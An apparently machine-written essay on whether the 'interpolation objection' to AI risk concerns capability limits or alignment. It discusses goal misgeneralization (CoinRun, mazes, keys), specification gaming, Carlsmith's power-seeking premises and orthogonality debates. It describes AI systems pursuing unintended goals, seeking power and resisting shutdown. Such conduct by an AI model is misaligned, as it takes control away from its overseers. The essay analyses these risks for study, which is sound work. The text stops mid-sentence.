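# Whether the interpolation objection to AI risk is a claim about capability limits or about alignment

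## The interpolation objection and the terms needed to judge it

The interpolation objection is an argument against the worry that advanced AI systems might slip out of human control. People who raise it hold that neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all current AI, behave sensibly only near the examples they learned from, and so cannot pursue goals coherently in novel situations. ("Coherently" means that a sequence of choices competently advances some one outcome, whether or not anyone intended that outcome.)

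A practitioner might argue that a neural network is a very flexible curve fitted to a great deal of data. Its answers are usually good when a question is close to that data and worthless when it is far away. To seize even a data centre, a machine would have to act competently through a long run of situations that appear nowhere in its training, and fitted curves don't do that. The practitioner would conclude that people who fear such a machine have misunderstood the technology.

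The technical half of the objection is close to textbook material. François Chollet, in *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and warns that they break down when a situation falls outside the training data. His example is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because it never had sofas to learn from. His warning concerns networks whose parameters stay frozen after training, and he treats newer systems that search or adjust themselves while working on a problem as a different case. Chollet is advising engineers here, and the objector adds the inference that a brittle system is harmless.

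Some researchers come close to taking that step when asked directly about risk. Grace (2017), who helped survey machine-learning researchers for the group AI Impacts, asked what people who worry about AI misunderstand most, and 74 respondents wrote an answer. She guessed that several of her categories of answer came down to the same view, that current systems look great in the few examples people see but often can't handle slight variations on them, and are therefore unimaginably far from human-level AI.

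The short reply to the objection is that a system unable to handle novelty could neither take over the world nor transform it, since running a company or finding a new scientific theory also leads to situations that no training set contains. If the objection is right, it is a reason to expect less of neural networks, or to expect it later, but it leaves open what goals a network that could handle novelty would have. The strength of this reply depends partly on whether the objector doubts that skills carry over to new situations or only that goals do, and partly on how much novelty a world-changing system would have to face.

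### Between the known points and beyond them

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples, called the training data, come close to the right ones.

A toy version fits in a few lines. The essay *On Knowledge Extrapolation in AI Models* offers four points of an unknown function: at $x=-2.0$, $-1.1$, $0.0$ and $0.9$ it takes the values $1.2$, $1.8$, $3.1$ and $3.7$. Suppose one person fits the best straight line to these points and another fits a cubic curve that goes exactly through all four. Writing $u=x+0.55$, which just measures from the middle of the data, the two fits are approximately

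$$y=2.45+0.902u \qquad\text{and}\qquad y=2.45+1.236u-0.178u^3.$$

The line and the cubic differ by less than 0.2 anywhere between $x=-2.0$ and $x=0.9$. At $x=-0.5$ the line gives 2.50 and the cubic 2.51, so the choice between them hardly matters. At $x=4$ the line gives 6.6 and the cubic −8.7, and the four points don't determine which fit is right there. Interpolation is reading a fitted curve between known points, and extrapolation is reading it past the last of them.

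Images work in a similar way, though "between" is harder to picture. In his chapter *Fundamentals of ML*, Chollet considers handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Of the $256^{784}$ possible images, only a tiny fraction look like digits. That fraction has a structure in which a slightly altered digit is still a digit, and any digit can be morphed into any other through a series of digit-like shapes. A network with enough examples from this region can therefore interpret a new digit from nearby examples. Chollet concludes that generalization, the ability to do well on unseen inputs, depends more on the structure of the data than on the network, and that the training examples have to cover the region densely.

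Researchers call an input or situation out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from those in training. A stranger's handwritten seven is new to the network but not out-of-distribution, because it is the same kind of thing as the training examples. The leopard-print sofa is out-of-distribution for a network whose training included no sofas. The difference can also be just a change in how often familiar things appear.

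Here, "interpolation" has Chollet's looser sense of handling new inputs through their closeness to training examples. The word also has stricter technical senses. In one, a new input must lie inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example. In another, the "interpolation regime", a model fits its training data with zero error.

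The choice of sense matters because hardly any network interpolates by the convex-hull standard. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about eleven trillion examples, and a digit image has 784 dimensions. They also tested a trained network's internal representations of real photographs. Using 10 randomly chosen dimensions of the representation, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images; using 30, 1% did. They infer that successful networks almost always extrapolate, and that hull membership is a poor guide to performance.

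Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in a network's last hidden layer, the final internal stage before the output, most test samples do lie in the hull. He agreed, though, that the hull is the wrong thing to look at: measures of proximity to the training data tracked accuracy better. That is some support for using the loose sense. (The words had gone without a definition for a surprisingly long time. A footnote in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which adopts the convex hull, reports that a search of the machine-learning literature turned up none.)

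### The risk argument under attack

The objector wants to dismiss a worry about competent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a version of this worry for modern networks. In its scenario, a developer trains a large network to predict data such as text, then fine-tunes it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the network for outputs that human raters prefer. Because raters can only reward what looks good to them, the network might acquire goals that earn high ratings in training but differ from those its developer intended.

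Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment begins. Once deployed, the system meets situations that its fine-tuning did not cover. If it plans well in those situations, its plans will serve the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues expect such a system to acquire resources and avoid shutdown in pursuit of that goal, and to be hard to detect before deployment because it may behave well throughout testing.

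The alignment problem, in their terms, is the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Alignment difficulty is how hard that is for a system that is already highly capable. Because this definition assumes a highly capable system, someone can think alignment is extremely difficult and also think that no such system will exist for a century.

### Two ways to fail in a new situation

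Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy (a trained system's way of choosing actions) can fail outside its training distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances an unintended high-level goal.

Their example of the latter is a toy environment that Langosco and colleagues described in 2022, in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. At test time there were more keys than boxes, but nothing else had changed. The agent kept collecting keys efficiently, though most were now useless. In training, the goals of opening boxes and collecting keys had led to much the same behaviour, just as the line and the cubic agree between the four points. Langosco and colleagues found something similar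 in an agent that played the video game CoinRun, which remained skilful on new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), which grew out of work on the report *Risks from Learned Optimization*, drew the same distinction earlier. It discusses mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects a mesa-optimiser for its results on the "base objective", the one the developers chose, but it may end up with a different objective. Off the training distribution, Mikulik writes, it may break, or it may robustly achieve an objective different from the base objective. Both outcomes score badly on the base objective, so anyone who treats robustness as a single quantity, how well the system keeps working when conditions change, would record them as the same failure. Mikulik proposes two axes instead, capability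 and alignment, which give four cases.

| In a new situation | The intended goal carries over | The intended goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Capability carries over | The system works as its developers hoped | Goal misgeneralization: the system competently pursues something else, like the agent hoarding useless keys |
| Capability does not carry over | Capability misgeneralization: the system aims at the right thing and does it badly | Also capability misgeneralization: the system's aim is wrong, but it is too confused to advance any goal |

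An objector who says that networks fail in novel situations expects them to be in the bottom row, but the risk argument is about the upper right cell.

Mikulik thinks the competent failure is "in general more dangerous" because of what can happen when people notice that something is wrong and try to switch the system off. A system that has broken down can do little about it, but one whose skills extend to shutdown attempts might hinder them, because being switched off would interfere with whatever it is pursuing. So more robustness isn't always better, because extra capability in new situations is good only insofar as the right objective comes with it. For some systems, he suggests, we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

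Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a system that plans explicitly. Such a system has a transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action, and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, which scores the predicted states. The system imagines sequences of actions and picks one that scores well. Improving the transition model will probably reduce the system's incompetent mistakes. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions make the system better at reaching the outcomes that the bias favours. Work that reduces capability misgeneralization can therefore make goal misgeneralization worse.

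Mikulik admits that the two axes are hard to measure. Readers who commented on his note couldn't agree on whether even a simple image classifier that gets a panda wrong lacks skill or has learned an objective other than "classify pandas accurately". One commenter offered planning robots as a clearer case of failed capability. In unfamiliar settings they often do poorly even by the reward function that engineers wrote for them, because finding a good plan is too hard for their search. Yet an observer who wrongly assumed that the robot was planning perfectly would take its clumsy behaviour as evidence of some other goal. The same commenter thought that one can often tell the difference in practice, for example by testing how the system responds to fine-tuning or different prompts, and added that the distinction matters because capability failures may go away as systems grow, while alignment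 failures may get worse.

### Transformative AI, timelines and cruxes

The reply to the objector refers to transforming the world, a phrase with a fairly specific history. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test that a system can pass in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human labor. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might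 be.

The definition concerns a system's effects and leaves open how much the system resembles a person. Karnofsky explicitly allows for transformative systems that lack many human abilities and beat people in only a few domains. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but stressed that nobody could forecast it with much certainty. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said that he does not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng dismisses the danger because it might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and a person can accept this argument without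 holding any view about whether such systems would be easy to align.

Grace suspected that timing explained a good part of the disagreement in her survey. She had what she called a weak impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, and therefore that anyone who does worry expects dangerous AI soon. They then respond by explaining how far away it is.

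We can check whether an explanation like that addresses the real disagreement by looking for the crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's conclusion. Suppose a researcher dismisses AI risk on the grounds that neural networks only interpolate, but later becomes convinced that they handle novel situations well. If she then starts to worry, her crux was the limits of neural networks. She might instead stay calm, perhaps because she thinks competent systems would be easy to steer. In that case her crux was the difficulty of alignment, and interpolation had little to do with her conclusion.

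## The argument that the objection concerns capability, not alignment

The short reply to the objector, written out in steps, has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Neural networks do not act coherently in novel situations.
2. A system must act coherently in novel situations in order to be transformative.
3. So neural networks will not be transformative.

Line 1 is the interpolation objection. Line 2 is the bridge premise, which connects a fact about how networks behave with a prediction about their effect on the world. Together they entail line 3, which is a capability-limits claim, meaning a claim that some kind of system will not become transformative, or not soon.

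Line 3 implies nothing about how a transformative system would behave. If there are no transformative networks, then "every transformative network is harmless" and "every transformative network is harmful" are both trivially true, because no network exists that could be a counterexample. An alignment claim says how likely a highly capable system is to pursue unintended goals, so it would have to be about a network that does handle novelty or about some other kind of machine, and the objection describes neither.

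The bridge premise isn't true by definition, since Karnofsky's definition allows for a system that changes the world without ever encountering unfamiliar situations. The obvious ways of changing the world do involve unfamiliar situations, but whether less obvious ways could avoid them is a factual question.

### The argument in probabilities

Suppose we measure risk as the chance that transformative AI arrives ($T$) times the chance that it has harmful goals ($H$) if it does:

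$$\text{risk}=P(T)\times P(H\mid T).$$

This is crude, since a system with harmful goals might be unable to do much harm, and a system with no goals can still crash a car. But the product captures the worry the objector wants to dismiss.

Now take someone whose credence in the objection is $q$. She thinks that if the objection is false, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) produces a transformative system with chance $t$, and that such a system has harmful goals with chance $h$. If the objection is true, the bridge premise tells her that the chance of a transformative network is zero. So her overall chance of a transformative network is $(1-q)t$, her chance of one with harmful goals is $(1-q)th$, and

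$$P(H\mid \text{transformative network})=\frac{(1-q)\,t\,h}{(1-q)\,t}=h.$$

The $q$ cancels. Every transformative network is one of which the objection is false, so a higher $q$ makes transformative networks less likely without changing what they would be like. (If $q$ is exactly 1 the fraction becomes 0/0, which seems right: someone certain of the objection doesn't expect any transformative networks to have opinions about.)

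To take an example with invented numbers, someone might give deep learning a 0.5 chance of leading to transformative AI, some other approach a 0.1 chance of getting there first, and either kind of system a 0.2 chance of having harmful goals. The risk is then $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. If this person becomes 90% confident of the objection, the chance for deep learning falls to $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The other two probabilities stay the same, so the risk falls to $0.15\times0.2=0.03$.

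She has cut her estimate by three quarters, which is a good reason to worry less. But she still puts the probability that a transformative system would have harmful goals at 0.2. Most of the remaining risk, 0.02 out of 0.03, comes from the other approaches, which the objection didn't address.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for the objection has no other bearing on goals, and there are at least two reasons to doubt this. One is that the leopard-print sofa example suggests that networks rely on surface features that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Ngo and colleagues think harmful goals could arise similarly. A network might learn to pursue a feature of its environment for its own sake if that feature regularly accompanies reward. They suggest resources as a likely candidate because many real tasks involve acquiring them. They expect training on a wider range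 of tasks to remove many such correlations, though perhaps not all. So someone who accepts the objection because of the sofa example might reasonably put $h$ higher than 0.2.

The other reason is that if deep learning stalls, alignment researchers get more time, which might lower $h$. Other approaches also get more time to succeed, so the 0.1 might rise. It then matters whether those approaches are equally dangerous. If their systems had a 0.4 chance of harmful goals rather than 0.2, becoming 90% confident of the objection would *raise* the average chance of harmful goals in a transformative system from about 0.23 to 0.33, because more of the remaining probability would come from the more dangerous systems. These connections between the objection and alignment are real, but each needs a premise beyond the claim that networks interpolate.

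### If the bridge premise is only roughly true

Suppose now that a network which can't act coherently in novel situations still has a 0.2 chance of being transformative, perhaps because so much valuable work is routine. Suppose also that such a network has harmful goals with chance 0.05, because it is too easily confused to pursue much of anything. (These numbers are invented too.) At 90% credence in the objection, the chance of a transformative network is

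$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.2=0.23,$$

and the chance of a transformative network with harmful goals is

$$0.1\times0.5\times0.2+0.9\times0.2\times0.05=0.019.$$

The conditional chance of harmful goals on the deep-learning route is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.08. It was 0.2 before, so the objection has become partly a claim about alignment.

| Invented case | Deep learning gets there | Another route gets there first | $P(T)$ | $P(H\mid T)$, all routes | Risk |
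|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credence in the objection | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% credence, bridge premise holds | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 90% credence, bridge premise weakened | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.039 |

The total risk is slightly higher in the last row than in the row above it. An objector who weakens the bridge premise can say a typical transformative system is safer, but she also has to expect more transformative systems.

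Even a 0.02 chance that limited networks would be transformative makes a difference if the objector is confident enough. At 90% credence in the objection, the conditional chance of harmful goals for deep learning is 0.16, close to where it started. At 99% credence it falls to 0.08, because most of the transformative networks the objector expects are now limited ones. So the people who are surest that networks only interpolate have the most reason to ask what a limited network could do, and why it would be safer.

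### Three versions of the objection

"Networks only interpolate" can mean several things. In the general version, neither skills nor goals carry over to novel situations. In the split version, skills carry over but the coherent pursuit of goals does not. In the coverage version, networks are competent only in areas where training data is dense, though those areas may include most valuable work.

Only the general version reduces wholly to a capability claim. If skills don't carry over, a network can neither seize a data centre nor run an original research programme. Someone who holds this version could still deny that transforming the world requires much novelty, but she would then hold the coverage version instead.

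A network might solve a chemistry problem unlike any it has seen but be unable to string together months of decisions towards one outcome. The objector's best reply is that such a network could transform the world anyway, because people would supply the goals. Carlsmith (2021) gives this some support in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report that on the whole argues for worrying. He separates systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives from systems that merely write plans on request. A text predictor that completes "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" might be good at planning without having any plans. He also notes that translating languages or classifying proteins didn't seem to need goal-directed planning, at least at the level systems had reached in 2021, and that perhaps most of the work in automating powerful capabilities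 will be similar.

If so, the split version is an alignment claim. A highly capable system would be unlikely to pursue unintended goals because it would be unlikely to pursue any goal for long.

Ngo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that skills and goals can be separated so neatly. They think a network does well outside its fine-tuning data because it has learned robust, high-level representations of the world. Its goals would probably be built from the same representations, and so would carry over to new situations too. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English, but which also followed them in French. They also expect developers and training to push networks towards planning to achieve goals, because it is an efficient way to use limited data.

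The French example is limited evidence, because answering one French instruction takes only a few paragraphs of coherent behaviour, and the split objector is talking about much longer stretches. The agent that went on hoarding useless keys is a bigger problem for her view, since it kept pursuing a goal after conditions changed, though only in a toy world. Ngo and colleagues themselves called robust goal-directed planning in large language models an open problem. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and one of them named the amount of goal-directedness to expect as a key uncertainty.

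The split objector has a bigger problem, because her limitation applies to good goals as well. If a network can't stick to an unintended goal through months of strange situations, it can't stick to its owner's goal either, so she can't expect it to run a company. She has to hold that question-answering machines can transform the world while people do all the long-range planning. Carlsmith expects pressure against that arrangement because planning systems would be very useful, they might be the most efficient way to get certain work done, and planning might emerge as a byproduct of sophistication even if nobody aimed for it. If the objector answers that developers will try to build such systems and fail, she is again making a claim about capability.

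In the coverage version of the argument, an AI system could meet Karnofsky's definition by doing most ordinary jobs cheaply. People have done these jobs for a long time and documented them heavily, so a network might do them without going beyond its training data. That data contains no examples of an AI system taking over the world, so the objector can expect a system that is excellent at accounting but incapable of carrying out a coup.

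Hadshar's review gives the coverage objector a further argument, which is that wrong goals often come with failures of competence. Hadshar cites a skin-lesion classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, and so can't diagnose malignancy reliably on more varied data. To the extent that the two kinds of failure occur together, Hadshar says, systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to be deployed. The objector's best reply is therefore that a network with a wrong goal will do bad work on familiar inputs, which somebody will notice, and that any network performs poorly on unfamiliar ones.

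This seems too optimistic about situations that resemble the training data. A system can learn the wrong goal even there if its developers reward the wrong thing, which researchers call specification gaming. Hadshar describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in a circle, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. Anyone watching could see that problem, but it was harder to see in a healthcare screening system that was in use in 2019. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and because the health system spent less on Black patients, it rated them as less sick than White patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses. Denser data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the system was already predicting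 what its developers had asked it to.

Hadshar finds the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for goal misgeneralization fairly speculative. This makes it harder for the interpolation objection to settle the question of alignment, because the objection concerns novel situations and specification gaming can occur without them. As of 2023, however, she knew of no catastrophic cases of specification gaming, and a coverage objector might accept many more such cases while denying that they could add up to a takeover.

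Her argument requires taking power to be unlike ordinary work, and it isn't clear that it is. Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business and military strategy, all of which people do for a living. In one of Ngo and colleagues' scenarios, AI assistants take on more and more decisions until they effectively control large corporations, and each step could be close to normal office work. Ngo and colleagues also point out that a network that doesn't generalize very far could still develop long-range goals if its developers train it directly on long tasks, such as running a large organization.

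The objector could answer that the combination is novel even if the parts are not, and that networks fail at novel combinations. This is a serious claim that researchers can test. But it also casts doubt on her premise that networks can do most valuable work, because much of that work combines familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. She needs a limit that would let networks transform the economy but prevent them from taking over. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and driverless cars are evidence about how much a system can do within such limits.

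### Where the objection falls among Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith breaks the case for worry into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, in his formulation:

1. It will be possible and financially feasible to build what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities (they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power), they plan in pursuit of objectives, and they have strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world represent fairly accurately what would come of gaining or keeping power over humans.
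2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they would meet in deployment than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will scale until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
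6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the first premise at about 65% and all six together at about 5%, though he called the overall figure highly unstable. Dividing 5% by 65% gives roughly 8% for the other five premises together, given the first. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had become more confident that APS systems were coming or more pessimistic about controlling them.

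The general version of the interpolation objection is that premise 1 is false, at least for systems built with deep learning. Carlsmith thinks that a probability below 10% for that premise would be "weirdly confident". If an objector persuaded him to lower it to exactly 10% and he changed nothing else, his original overall estimate of 5% would fall to a little under 1%. The 8% for everything after premise 1 would not change, just as the 0.2 did not change in the invented example.

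The split version also denies premise 1, although it looked like an alignment claim when the question was how a *transformative* system would behave. Carlsmith asks about alignment only for systems that plan, so a highly skilled system that doesn't coherently pursue goals doesn't meet his definition, and the question of alignment never comes up. Hadshar, who matches Carlsmith's premises to her own list of claims, also treats goal-directedness as a precondition of the risk, separate from misalignment. So one objector could describe the split version as "capable AI will be safe" and another as "dangerous AI won't be built", and they might not disagree about anything.

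It makes more sense to ask an objector which systems she means than whether her claim is "about alignment". If she means all highly capable systems, the split version bears on how likely they are to pursue unintended goals, but it doesn't if she means only those that plan competently in unfamiliar situations.

The coverage version can apply to several premises. Someone who holds it might doubt that a network's grasp of power would stay accurate in situations unlike its training data, which is a doubt about strategic awareness and so about premise 1. Or she might grant that APS systems will exist and seek power when something unusual happens, but expect them to be bad at it, which means rejecting premise 4 or premise 5. Neither position shows that premise 3, which concerns the difficulty of alignment, is false.

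### A similar charge against the risk argument

The bridge premise makes it harder for objectors to hold that networks are too limited to threaten anyone but good enough to change the world. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make nearly the opposite complaint about people who worry about AI risk. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

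Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its main term changes meaning, so Müller and Cannon try using one meaning throughout.

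If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that greatly exceeds people at almost everything should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful. AlphaZero plays board games at a superhuman level but isn't dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider "frames" as a feature of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that could work out the importance of staying switched on wouldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

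An interpolation objector can agree with much of this. A machine that can't leave its frame is much like a network that can't cope with novelty, and Müller and Cannon don't think such a machine is an existential risk, although they accept that it could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their argument about a machine that *can* leave its frame goes further than the interpolation objection. If such a machine can also reflect on its goals, and this reflection usually leads to better goals, then $h$ is low for exactly the systems that satisfy the bridge premise. That would be an alignment claim, and it doesn't depend on the limits of neural networks.

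Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine can think about its goals, but it needs a standard to decide whether a new goal would be better, and that standard is its current goal. A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by which choice leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

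He treats the Go player similarly. The machine can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, but it rejects that thought as false because it measures utility in games of Go, all else equal. On this view, the machine isn't missing an insight that a cleverer machine would have had.

Häggström acknowledges that much of his argument depends on what "negative utility" means. His reasoning mostly fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals such as making paperclips.

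That assumption is probably the weakest point of his reply when we apply it to neural networks. Ngo and colleagues allow that a network might learn several goals, some aligned and some not, which interact in complicated ways. Such a network has no single standard for judging a proposed change, and Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect because their goals conflict. So reflection might matter more for a trained network than for a paperclip maximizer. It still wouldn't follow that reflection would lead the network to good goals. Ngo and colleagues point out that training selects goals for their effect on training performance, along with biases towards things like simplicity. They see no reason for a model to favour aligned goals, all else equal, just because it understands what its developers wanted.

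In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) also rejects the idea that high intelligence guarantees good goals. He argues that those who tie intelligence to moral reasoning misunderstand the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. He also argues that those who appeal to objective moral truths with the power to motivate misunderstand what that power implies.

Even if Häggström and Dung are right, the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a very intelligent system *could* have harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from this theoretical possibility to a stronger claim and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is right about the thesis itself, which rules out a proof that $h$ is zero but gives no reason to think that $h$ is 0.2 rather than 0.002. Choosing between such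 values requires evidence about the goals that training produces and what happens to them when circumstances change.

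## The CoinRun agent: skill that transferred when the goal did not

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't played before. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching lava or a monster ends the level, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

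Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The network saw only the pixels on the screen and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and changed nothing else. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same points during training, so the rewards did not favor learning one over the other.

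### How often the agent missed the coin

The failures are hard to count because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that switched randomly between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

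The script is an imperfect comparison, since it presumably dies more often than the trained agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible in their own replication, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had slightly more influence on their agent, which missed it less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score is quite different from the original, and report that one of the original authors confirmed using another baseline. All three groups agree that the agent was mostly running for the end of the level.

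Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) greatly reduced the failures, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. When the training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. This poses a different problem for the general version of the objection, because the *intended* goal carried over to positions the agent had never trained on.

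A small share of corrective examples won't always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, which is easy to see in a simplified form. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and an agent with the wrong goal loses $c$ points on each of those levels. Its average loss is

$$\alpha c.$$

If the wrong goal costs the agent a 10-point coin on at most 2% of levels, its average score falls by at most 0.2 points out of 10. Training that only gets to within 2% of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. The paper proves a general version of this result for training that aims at high average reward. It also proves that training for minimax regret is robust to the problem. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable score, and minimax training tries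 to make the worst shortfall small, so a large shortfall matters even if it occurs only on rare levels.

### Mazes and keys

In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in randomly generated mazes. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained the agent with the cheese in a larger region around the corner, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The fix was therefore harder to achieve in the maze than in CoinRun.

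In another maze, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem at test time, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were equally consistent with "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line", so the network's learning biases determined which one it followed.

The keys-and-chests agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely picked up every key before opening the last chest, even though collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gave the agent a target more often than opening chests did. Sometimes the agent even started trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and kept trying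 for the rest of the episode.

An objector could fairly cite that last behaviour as evidence for her view. The agent had mistaken a picture of its possessions for objects in the maze, and she expects this kind of confusion when conditions change. The same agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal skilfully in one episode and get stuck in another.

### Whether "go right" is a goal

A sceptic might also doubt that the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. Perhaps it had only a habit of moving right and some reflexes for jumping over obstacles.

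Langosco and colleagues found some evidence that the network had no single objective and that its two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. One part, the "actor", chooses moves, and the other, the "critic", estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

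The maze is better evidence of goal pursuit. A mouse that always moved up and right would soon hit a dead end, so to reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze, the mouse has to choose a route that suits that maze. The agent's choices competently advance one outcome, which is all that coherent action requires, but they do so only for the length of a short game.

To make "acting towards a goal" more precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system did. One is that the system was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it was a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If $w$ is the prior probability of each reward or rule, the average probability of the record under the two explanations is

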